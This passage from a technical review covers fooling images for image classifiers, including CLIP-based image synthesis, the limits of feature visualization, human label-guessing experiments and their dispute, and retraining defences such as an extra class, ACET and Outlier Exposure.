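*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) adjusted the input of a fixed BigGAN generator to find images that two classifiers assigned, each with high probability, to different classes. The researchers ran eight searches for each of the six pairs of four classifiers on each of 56 pairs of classes, or 2,688 in all. They wanted three images for each combination, 1,008 in total. The planned searches produced 991, and extra searches produced the rest. Training the generator on photographs therefore did not prevent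 the search from finding images on which the classifiers disagreed.

### Images built at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made recognizable pictures from CLIP, the image-text model, with neither adversarial training nor a generator. They built each picture from layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, enlarged to full size and added together:

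x = ½ + ½ tanh(sum over r of resize(Pᵣ))

Pᵣ is the layer with r by r pixels, and the tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent changes all the layers at once to raise the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and a caption's.

The layers amplify changes that neighbouring pixels share. Each pixel of a half-resolution layer covers four pixels of the full image, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If the four gradients are all +1, the sum is +4, and a step of size 1 moves all four pixels by four units. If they are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the sum is zero and the layer's pixel does not change. Fine noise can therefore enter only through the high-resolution layers, while broad shapes build up through many layers at once.

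Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method:

- Changing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns.
- Adding random shifts, pixel noise and an average over three CLIP models produced some structure, but the image was not coherent.
- Adding the layers produced a recognizable picture.

The full method took 100 steps. Neither the layers nor the shifts and noise were enough alone. A single CLIP model was enough, but some CLIP models worked very badly, and the researchers found no obvious reason. They also adjusted the target with extra phrases, for example by subtracting the embedding of "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the caption from appearing as text in the picture. They show example results but no standard quality score or test with independent viewers.

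The method's prior favours coarse structure but contains no information about volcanoes or flags, so when the search produces a recognizable volcano, its appearance must come mostly from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker conclude that all discriminative models contain "seeds of generation". This goes further than their evidence, because their main experiments used CLIP, which learned from captions rather than from a fixed list of labels. Captions can describe a whole scene, so training on them rewards representing layout more than training a classifier to separate 1,000 classes does.

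*Discriminative Score Function* (2026) uses a fixed discriminative model to calculate how an image should change at each step, much as a diffusion model does. It notes that earlier attempts to make images from classifiers usually needed extra help, such as frequency penalties, a separate generator or further training of the classifier.

### Does a recognizable image show that the classifier knows the object?

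A classifier might know what a volcano looks like in the sense that it contains enough information to help draw one, or in the sense that it gives a low score to everything else. Fort and Whitaker's pictures are evidence that CLIP has the first ability, but their failed pictures are evidence against the second, because noise can match a caption's embedding almost perfectly.

Recognizable images and noise can both get the same high score from a classifier, so the two kinds of result don't contradict each other. An unconstrained search usually finds noise, and adding a prior leads it to more familiar images. A fooling image therefore shows that the classifier can give a high score when the object is absent, but not that it has learned nothing about the object.

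*I know it when I see it* (2017) argues that people can interpret optimized images intuitively only because of regularization, which expresses a network's features in terms of natural images. If a unit responds to a fine pattern that people find meaningless, regularization that removes such patterns will hide the most important part of what the unit detects. Without regularization, however, the resulting noise may never occur in photographs and so may reveal little about how the network handles them.

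How much a recognizable image shows about the classifier therefore depends on the strength of the prior. A generator trained on photographs can supply the shape of a dog, which a smoothness penalty can't do. Researchers can check for this by using the same prior with several classifiers, since features that appear with all of them probably come from the prior.

A single optimized image can also mislead about a real feature. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

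### Tests with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether optimized images help people predict what a network responds to. They studied feature maps in the network GoogLeNet. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image.

In each trial, a participant looked at reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. The references were either optimized images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the feature map more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who had no reference images did little better.

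| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest image only | 23 | 73% | 64% |

The optimized images helped, but photographs helped more in every condition. With photographs, participants were also more confident when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did only slightly better on feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones.

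Photographs had an advantage because the question was also about photographs, although Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how networks respond to natural images. The test was also easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. The result may not apply to subtler comparisons or to other ways of making optimized images.

Newer and more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people about the features of six vision transformers. Participants predicted where in a new image a feature would respond, or described what it represented. CLIP and three other general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than classifiers of the same size trained on labels. The study measures how easy the features are to understand,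 which limits what any visualization of them can achieve.

### Do networks process these images like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the images can be completely unrelated to how a network responds to photographs. They modified GoogLeNet so that a unit that responded to photographs of feathers produced a picture of a donut when researchers visualized it. The modification combines a feather unit F and a donut unit D with a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for optimized images:

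A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A is the new unit and k is a large constant, such as 1,000. For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut term is zero and A equals F. For an optimized image, E is 0, so the feather term is zero and A equals D. The classifier can tell the two apart from the start of the search because the search begins with noise, and it was 99.49% accurate. Replacing every visualization in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A similar trick made units produce a picture of the Mona Lisa.

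This requires someone to tamper with the network, so the researchers also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They made an optimized image for each label and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The optimized images scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose in the last third.

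Some difference in the earliest layers is expected, since optimized images have unusual colours and textures. The low similarity in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because Olah and colleagues had described some of those layers as responding to parts of objects. The test covered only one network and one visualization method, so other priors or newer networks might perform differently.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the best and worst inputs of a function say little about its other values unless one already knows a lot about the function. Consider two linear functions of two inputs between 0 and 1:

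f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b and g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

The functions f and g both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest value, 1, at (1, 1). But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who knew only the inputs with the highest and lowest values could not tell whether the value at (1, 0) was closer to 1 or 0. The proof concerns guarantees for whole classes of functions, including neural networks, and the networks people actually train may be easier to predict than the worst case.

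Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods, including real photographs that activate the same unit. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate explanations based on them too.

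## Can people predict which label a network will give?

People can often guess which label a network gave to a fooling image if they choose from a short list of mostly unrelated labels. They do much worse when the other labels fit the image equally well. Psychologists later tested the 2014 images on independent viewers and disagreed about what the results meant.

### Eight guessing experiments

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. The first experiment used 48 CPPN images from the 2014 paper. AlexNet had given these images labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". Each of 200 online participants saw every image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images.

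Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a round golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice for each image as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, and agreement fell to 62%.

In the third experiment, participants saw all 48 labels at once. One group tried to guess AlexNet's label, and another answered the question "What is this?" by picking from the same list. The two groups agreed with AlexNet almost equally often, about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. In the first group, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images.

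The fourth experiment used eight images of static. On each trial, participants saw all eight images, one label and five photographs of the labelled object, such as a robin, and picked the image that matched best. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Zhou and Firestone note that people who look closely at these images can see a small shape, often near the centre.

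Accuracy in this experiment rose over the eight trials, which the researchers interpret as learning. But the same images stayed on the screen, so participants could also have improved by ruling out images they had already matched.

The last three experiments used altered versions of recognizable things:

- **Digits:** Participants saw handwritten digits that LeNet mislabelled after an attack had changed some of their pixels. They picked the machine's answer from the nine other digits.
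- **Photographs:** A patch of noise in one corner made a network mislabel each photograph, for example by labelling a subway train as a milk can. Participants chose between the network's label and a random one.
- **Rendered objects:** A misleading texture made a network mislabel a 3D object from several angles, for example by labelling an orange as a power drill. Participants saw three views and chose between two labels.

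The changes in these images were usually visible. Up to 14% of a digit's pixels had changed, and the corner patches sometimes looked like miniature versions of the object in the network's label. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon.

The table shows the results of all eight experiments. The last two columns show the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, and the share of images on which participants agreed with it more often than chance.

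| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPPN patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| The same patterns | Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% | 79% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% | 81% |
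| 8 images of static | One of the 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered digits | The 9 other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| 106 rendered objects | Network's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

### The same knowledge can give very different scores

A two-option test can produce high agreement even if participants notice very little. Suppose AlexNet labels an orange blob "bagel", and four of the other 47 labels also name orange things. A participant who notices only the colour can rule out every label for something that isn't orange, but has to guess among the rest.

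If the test shows "bagel" and one random alternative, the alternative is not orange in 43 of 47 cases, and the participant picks "bagel". In the other four cases, they guess and are right half the time. The expected agreement is therefore (43 + 2) / 47, or about 96%. The same participant scores very differently in other tests:

| Options shown | Chance | Agreement from colour alone |
|---|---|---|
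| "Bagel" and one random label | 50% | 96% |
| All 48 labels | 2.1% | 20% |
| "Bagel" and three other orange things | 25% | 25% |

Real participants probably didn't have a useful cue for every image. Suppose a cue narrowed the 48 labels to five for half of the images, and participants guessed blindly on the rest. They would agree with the network on about 73% of images with two options and 11% with 48, close to the 74% and 10% in the experiments. Other combinations of cues would also fit, but participants could reach 74% agreement without recognizing the labeled objects in the images.

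### Counting people or counting answers

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data. Zhou and Firestone had reported average agreement only for their first experiment, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated it for the others. They objected that the share of participants above chance shows whether people agree with the network more than chance would predict, but not how much they agree.

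With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would get one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. A random guesser has a 26.4% chance of getting at least two matches and a 37.2% chance of getting exactly one. Under this measure, 45% of random guessers (26.4% plus half of 37.2%) would therefore appear to agree with the network.

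The observed figures of 88% and 90% are far above 45%, so participants were not simply guessing. But the average participant in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on only about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on even half.

Agreement also varied widely between images. In the 48-label experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. A few images looked like the object named in the label, such as a chain-link fence. Others had a feature that fitted several labels, including the one the network gave, such as the repeated rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard".

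The network's label was the most popular human answer for only 25% of the images when participants guessed the machine's answer, and for about 21% when they answered "What is this?" On average, it ranked ninth or tenth in popularity among the 48 labels. Random answers would put it around the middle, so people may have used the images to rule out many labels but been unable to settle on one.

The count of 21 images depends on how strictly one defines "above chance". In his published review of the reply for the journal eLife, Firestone pointed out that participants had chosen the network's label more than one time in 48 for 39 of the images. The count of 21 therefore includes images whose agreement was only slightly above chance. He added that in the two-option experiment, agreement was significantly above chance for 41 of the 48 images.

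### Five new experiments

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, each with 200 new participants, to find out what the agreement depended on.

The first experiment used ten of the 48 images, each with four labels. One group saw the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The other group saw the network's label and three that the researchers had chosen for sharing a visible feature with the image. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" appeared with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 available, with more than 99% confidence.

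Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye, which caused some of this drop. Firestone criticized this method in his review, and they agreed that it was a risk. They do not claim that people would score near chance with all 1,000 labels. But the result does show that the images did not lead participants to one particular label, although they had led the network to one.

The second experiment tested whether people and networks share an idea of certain objects, such as tiled roofs. The 2014 work had produced several fooling images for each class, and a separate group of 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like each of the ten classes. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the "most like" images and below chance on the "least like" ones. For example, they agreed 75% of the time on one image labelled "tile roof" but only about 17% of the time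 on another.

The third experiment used all four kinds of evolutionary fooling image from 2014, with ten options per image, so guessing would give 10% agreement with the network. Agreement was about 26% for images made against the ImageNet network. For images made against the digit network, it was 13.5% for CPPN patterns and 10.4% for static. The result for the CPPN patterns was statistically above chance, but Dujmović and colleagues attribute much of it to a habit of answering "0" or "1", which happened to match the network's label for some images.

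In the fourth experiment, the researchers started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a label more than 99% confidence. The resulting images looked like static. Participants saw three of these images and five photographs of an object, and tried to pick which of the three contained the object. On average they scored at chance (33.3%), and they did not score significantly above chance on any single image.

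In the first study, by contrast, people matched static to labels more often than chance. That static came from evolutionary search and had small central shapes. People's success therefore depends on how the images were made as well as on the kind of pattern, so a test on one set of fooling images can't show whether people can decipher fooling images in general.

The final experiment used 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks had confidently given the same label. Participants chose that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels, which they preferred.

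To choose these competing labels, the researchers asked 20 other people to name what they saw in each image, then picked similar labels from ImageNet's list. This is better than relying only on the researchers' own judgment, but labels based on people's descriptions will naturally appeal to other people. The below-chance result therefore shows only that the network's label was not the best description for people, and it could still have been a reasonable one.

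The fifth experiment also tests what Zhou and Firestone call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It predicts that attacks tend to produce images that people find similar to the target class if the noise is visible, the images work on several networks and from different views, and the target network recognizes ordinary images about as well as people do. The results with random alternatives fit this prediction. The gradient-made static from the fourth experiment isn't a counterexample, because the researchers did not select it for working on several networks.

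### What the two sides disagreed about

Part of the dispute is about what Zhou and Firestone set out to prove. In his review, Firestone says that they wanted to refute the 2014 paper's phrase "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". That only required people to do better than chance, and they did so in all eight experiments by either measure. Firestone also reports that Nguyen wrote to them that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

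Dujmović and colleagues reply that the 2014 paper claimed only that such images could exist, and had already noted that some became recognizable once a person knew the label. They also argue that Zhou and Firestone claimed more than this, since their 2019 paper called the agreement in the first experiment "surprisingly universal".

Firestone compares the two measures to two ways of testing a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not useless, even if the average loss is small. He also notes that a result of 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against one of 50%. Both points are correct, but the share of dieters who lose weight does not show how much they lose.

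The more important disagreement is about why people agree with the network. Firestone says both teams think participants made educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper interpreted its second experiment, in which participants preferred "bagel" to "pretzel", as evidence that they noticed "deeper features" of the images rather than superficial cues.

When a network gives its first label more than 99% confidence, its second label has less than 1% and may not be the one a person would find most tempting. The experiments with competing labels are a harder test of whether people and networks process the images in a similar way, and agreement in them was about as low as guessing would produce. Agreement above chance in the other experiments is well established, but it is weak evidence of similar processing.

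### Guessing, naming and seeing

People can guess a network's label better than chance for many evolved images, especially when the alternatives are random. The experiments mostly test guessing. Whether people would give an image that label themselves, and whether they see the object in it, are separate questions.

The evidence that people would name the images as the network does is weaker. When participants answered "What is this?" instead of guessing the machine's answer, their agreement with the network hardly changed. But they still picked from 48 labels, one of which was the network's, so someone who would never have thought of "pinwheel" could choose it from the list. Zhou and Firestone consider it unlikely that people could easily identify the labels without some idea of the options. A better test would be to ask people to name the images freely and count how often they give the network's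 label.

Zhou and Firestone also doubt that participants recognized most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog even though nobody thinks it is one, and a fooling image can look more like a bagel than a baseball without appearing to be a bagel. A classifier can't express this distinction because it can only pick the best label from its list. A chat model could express it in words, but none of these experiments tested one.

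*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to compare people's responses to ordinary images and two altered kinds. People saw "adversarial noise" images as meaningless, but AlexNet labelled them much like the originals. People could still recognize "adversarial interference" images, but AlexNet mislabelled them with high confidence.

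In the brain's early visual areas, the similarity between responses to the ordinary and altered images largely matched how similar the images looked to people. A model that predicted brain activity from ordinary images also worked for the interference images but not for the noise images. This suggests that the brain processes the noise images differently from pictures of objects, although the measurements don't rule out that people could guess some of the labels.

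*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) later defended guessing tests on broader grounds, distinguishing what a system knows from how well it can show that knowledge in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they did not understand gravity, yet they look longer at an object that floats without support. Similarly, a person who names a picture freely and a network that must pick from a fixed list are doing different tasks, so their answers may differ even if they notice the same features. Giving people a fixed list makes the comparison fairer.

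Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, extend this argument to synthetic speech commands made to fool machines. They argue that people often have perceptual knowledge they cannot report directly, so asking them outright can underestimate how much their perception overlaps with a machine's. Giving people a list of options can overestimate the overlap, because the list can contain information that the image does not. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* repeats Firestone's distinction in its advice on comparing AI systems with people, and notes that extra task demands can hide what a model can do.

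A fair test can still find a real difference between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds became slightly more likely to give the wrong label the attacker wanted, such as calling a cat a dog. Their accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks mislabelled the same kind of image with high confidence. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that human vision has no known adversarial examples in the strict sense used in machine learning. It treats people's mistakes on hard or ambiguous images and on visual illusions as different problems.

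The two teams also disagree about whether the limits of eyesight explain why people can't decipher some images. Zhou and Firestone point out that people may miss a pattern because it is too fine for their eyes, not because they understand objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues respond that one algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and that changing an object's colour or pose can also fool a network. Firestone accepts this for the regular patterns but still thinks eyesight may explain the results for static.

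### Images on which two classifiers disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested people in 2026 on images that made two robust (adversarially trained) classifiers disagree. The images came from a generator trained on photographs, so they contained object-like shapes, though some were ambiguous. This means they were not fooling images in the usual sense.

The two options for each image were the labels the two classifiers preferred, such as "lion" and "race car". This avoids random alternatives that are easy to rule out, since at least one classifier gave each label a high probability. Sixty people each judged 168 of the 1,008 images and rated how sure they were, so every image had ten human answers.

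| Comparison with a participant's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of four classifiers, on images made to fool it or its rival | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on images made with two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Another individual participant | 81.3% |

The near-chance agreement in the first row is partly built into the test. Whenever two classifiers disagree, a person's answer must match one and not the other, so the four averages must have a mean of 50%, whatever people answer. The test can still show whether one classifier matches people's answers better than the others, and none clearly did. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement.

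The ambiguity of the images does not explain why the four classifiers matched people's answers only about half the time. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine about 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people had labelled the same way, and on answers that participants had marked as "certain".

The other classifiers in the table were not used to choose the images, so the selection did not push their scores towards 50%. On average, the 17 additional classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than two participants agreed with each other. This is better evidence of a general gap between people and robust classifiers. The researchers found no significant link between a classifier's agreement with people and its size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its resistance to small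 adversarial changes.

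## Does training on rubbish images or an extra class solve the problem?

Training a classifier on rubbish images usually protects it against more rubbish of the same kind, but gives much weaker protection against images found by a new search or a different kind of rubbish. Researchers have tried adding a "none of these" output. They have also tried keeping the original labels and training the network to spread its confidence evenly across them when an image belongs to none.

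### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested the extra class in their 2014 paper. They evolved CPPN images that fooled a network, added these images to the training data as a new class, and trained a second network. Half of the images in the new class came from the last generation of each evolutionary run and half from the first, so the class also contained patterns that the search had not yet improved. They then ran the search again, against the second network.

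On handwritten digits, the extra class started with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit has. The researchers repeated the procedure until they had 15 networks, including the original, and added 1,000 new fooling images each time. By the end, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training data.

Retraining did not help. For 12 of the 14 retrained networks, the median confidence in newly evolved images was above 97%. It fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but returned to 97.6% or more with the next network each time. Error rates on real digits barely changed.

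On ImageNet, by contrast, retraining made the network much harder to fool. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class contains, because a smaller class had not prevented fooling. After retraining, the median confidence in new CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They ran the new network on 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder to find out what it had learned. The network put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although its training data included no pictures like them.

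This supports the explanation but also shows a weakness of the remedy. The network had learned to detect the general style of CPPN images, not whether a picture shows anything. If the extra class stands for unrecognizable images, those 45 answers are mistakes, because people had bred the pictures until they could name them.

The researchers did not attack the retrained network with static or gradient ascent, so the fall to 11.7% applies only to the kind of image in the extra class. The extra class also adds only one more term to the softmax denominator. A search that raises the confidence in "lion" therefore favours changes that lower the score for "fooling image", so it also searches for rubbish that doesn't look like the rubbish in the training data.

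### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They added a 1,001st class of 12,000 fooling images to each classifier, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. Within ten passes through the data, the classifiers were as accurate on photographs as before. The table shows the median confidence that each attack reached before and after retraining.

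| Classifier | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN, original budget | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct encoding, extended budget | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, original budget | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct encoding, extended budget | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, original budget | 79.48% | 75.42% |
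| ViT-B/16 | Direct encoding, extended budget | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

Direct encoding, which produces static, was the only attack that clearly failed after retraining. Its median confidence on ResNet-50 fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but the mean was still 16.06%, so the search did well on some classes. SPOOF, which changes one pixel at a time, fooled the same network with a median confidence of 99.72% while changing 1.74% of the pixels.

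The SPOOF figures from before and after retraining aren't directly comparable. SPOOF had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 afterwards, because its confidence was still rising when the original budget ran out. The higher figures show that an attacker with three times as many queries still succeeds, not that retraining made the classifiers easier to fool. The CPPN and direct-encoding attacks had the same budgets both times.

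The experiment's main limit is that the researchers trained only the last layer and froze the others. The last layer's only inputs are features, the numbers computed by the layer before it. If a fooling image and a photograph of a lion produce the same features, the last layer will give them the same label whatever its weights. Training the whole network can change the features.

The two AlexNet experiments suggest that it matters a great deal how much of the network is retrained. In 2014, training a whole new network cut the median confidence for CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%. In 2025, adjusting only the last layer, with a similar number of fooling images, cut it from 90.81% to 83.97%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", but they tested its weakest form. Their experiment doesn't show how well ViT-B/16 would resist SPOOF if all its layers had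 been trained on fooling images.

### Training for an even split

The alternative to an extra class is to train the network to respond to rubbish with an even split. Each training step then uses some ordinary images and some rubbish, and minimizes

average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of H(z) over rubbish images

The first term is the usual loss, where p_y(x) is the confidence in the correct label y for image x. The constant λ sets how much the rubbish counts. H(z) measures how far the confidences for a rubbish image z are from an even split over the K labels:

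H(z) = −(1/K) × [log p₁(z) + log p₂(z) + … + log p_K(z)]

With ten labels, H is lowest, at ln 10 or about 2.3, when every label gets 10%. If one label gets 99.99% and the other nine share the rest equally, H is about 10.3, so it heavily penalizes a confident label for rubbish. The penalty does not depend on which label gets the high probability, since all of them are wrong.

Hein and colleagues use a slightly different penalty, the logarithm of the highest confidence, which is also lowest when the classifier splits its confidence evenly across the classes. With either penalty, the choice of rubbish images matters more than the formula.

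### Noise, and the worst image near it

Noise is the easiest kind of rubbish image to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could train a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, which an ordinarily trained one almost always mislabelled. The training did not harm accuracy on real digits. But they could still fool the network by moving every pixel of a noise image one small step in the direction that raised a label's score.

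Hein and colleagues studied this gap in 2018. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing random values, then blurred them and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with these images and applies the penalty to them.

Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the penalty to the worst image near each noise image:

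maximum over u of log [highest confidence on u], where no value in u differs from z by more than 0.3

Here z is the noise image, and the training program looks for u with 40 steps of gradient ascent. The network then trains on u instead of z. The 2014 retraining on digits used images that had fooled earlier networks, while ACET makes new fooling images against the current network at every training step.

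To test the result, the researchers ran a longer search of 200 steps, starting from new noise images. The table gives the network's average confidence after this search. An even split across classes would give 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100.

| Training images | Test error, ordinary | Test error, CEDA | Test error, ACET | Confidence after search, ordinary | Confidence after search, CEDA | Confidence after search, ACET |
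|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Before the search, CEDA's average confidence on new noise images was exactly an even split among the classes, the ideal result, on all four datasets. On three of them, a search that changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 brought the confidence back to about 95% or more. The exception was MNIST, where CEDA did slightly better than ACET.

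A network can be right about almost all noise and still be easy to fool. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has the same size m. If each value changes by 0.3 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.3 × √3,072 × m, or 17m. If each value instead changes in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by 0.3 × 3,072 × m, or about 922m. Random sampling almost never produces such coordinated changes, so training on random samples rarely exposes the network to them. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument against using random noise to protect networks from small-perturbation adversarial examples.

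ACET fixed this without noticeably reducing accuracy. Average confidence on real CIFAR-10 photographs was 94.8%, against 94.9% with ordinary training. This is the best result among the retraining experiments. But the test closely resembled the training, because both searches started from blurred noise and stayed within 0.3 of it. The researchers did not test ACET on CPPN patterns or mostly black images, or with a search that could move any distance from its starting point.

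### Where ACET failed

Images that differ from the training noise are a harder test. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment on networks trained with ACET, multiplying unblurred random noise by a growing factor until the network gave some label 99.9% confidence. ACET raised the median factor needed from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but only from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and it stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The theorem about extreme distances still applies to these networks because they are still ReLU networks.

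The researchers also tested the scaled images after returning them to the valid pixel range. Ordinary networks had given nearly all of these more than 95% confidence. Networks trained with ACET gave that much confidence to none of the images on MNIST or CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10, and 50.2% on SVHN. The SVHN images were almost entirely white after scaling by a factor of about 50.

Unfamiliar photographs were a different problem. The table shows the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks on four other collections.

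| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

Training on noise made the networks much less confident about house numbers but barely changed their confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things. Similarly, ACET lowered the confidence of a network trained on MNIST digits from 65.4% to 23.9% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten letters. Some of that remaining confidence is reasonable, since some letters look just like digits.

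ACET also made networks less confident on small-perturbation adversarial examples, which were not used in training. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on these images fell from 100.0% to 63.3%. But using confidence to separate them from real photographs worked about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.512.

Hein and colleagues conclude that only changing the architecture can remove high confidence far from the training data, and that training can at best push it further away.

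### Using real images as the rubbish

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced noise with large collections of real images that contain none of the classifier's classes. Their method, Outlier Exposure, briefly trains an already trained classifier further, using the even-split penalty on these images. For the CIFAR and SVHN networks, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures scraped from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR.

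They then used the classifier's confidence as an out-of-distribution detector and tested this detector on kinds of images the classifier had not trained on, including textures, street scenes and several types of noise. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Classifier trained on | Without Outlier Exposure | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
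| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

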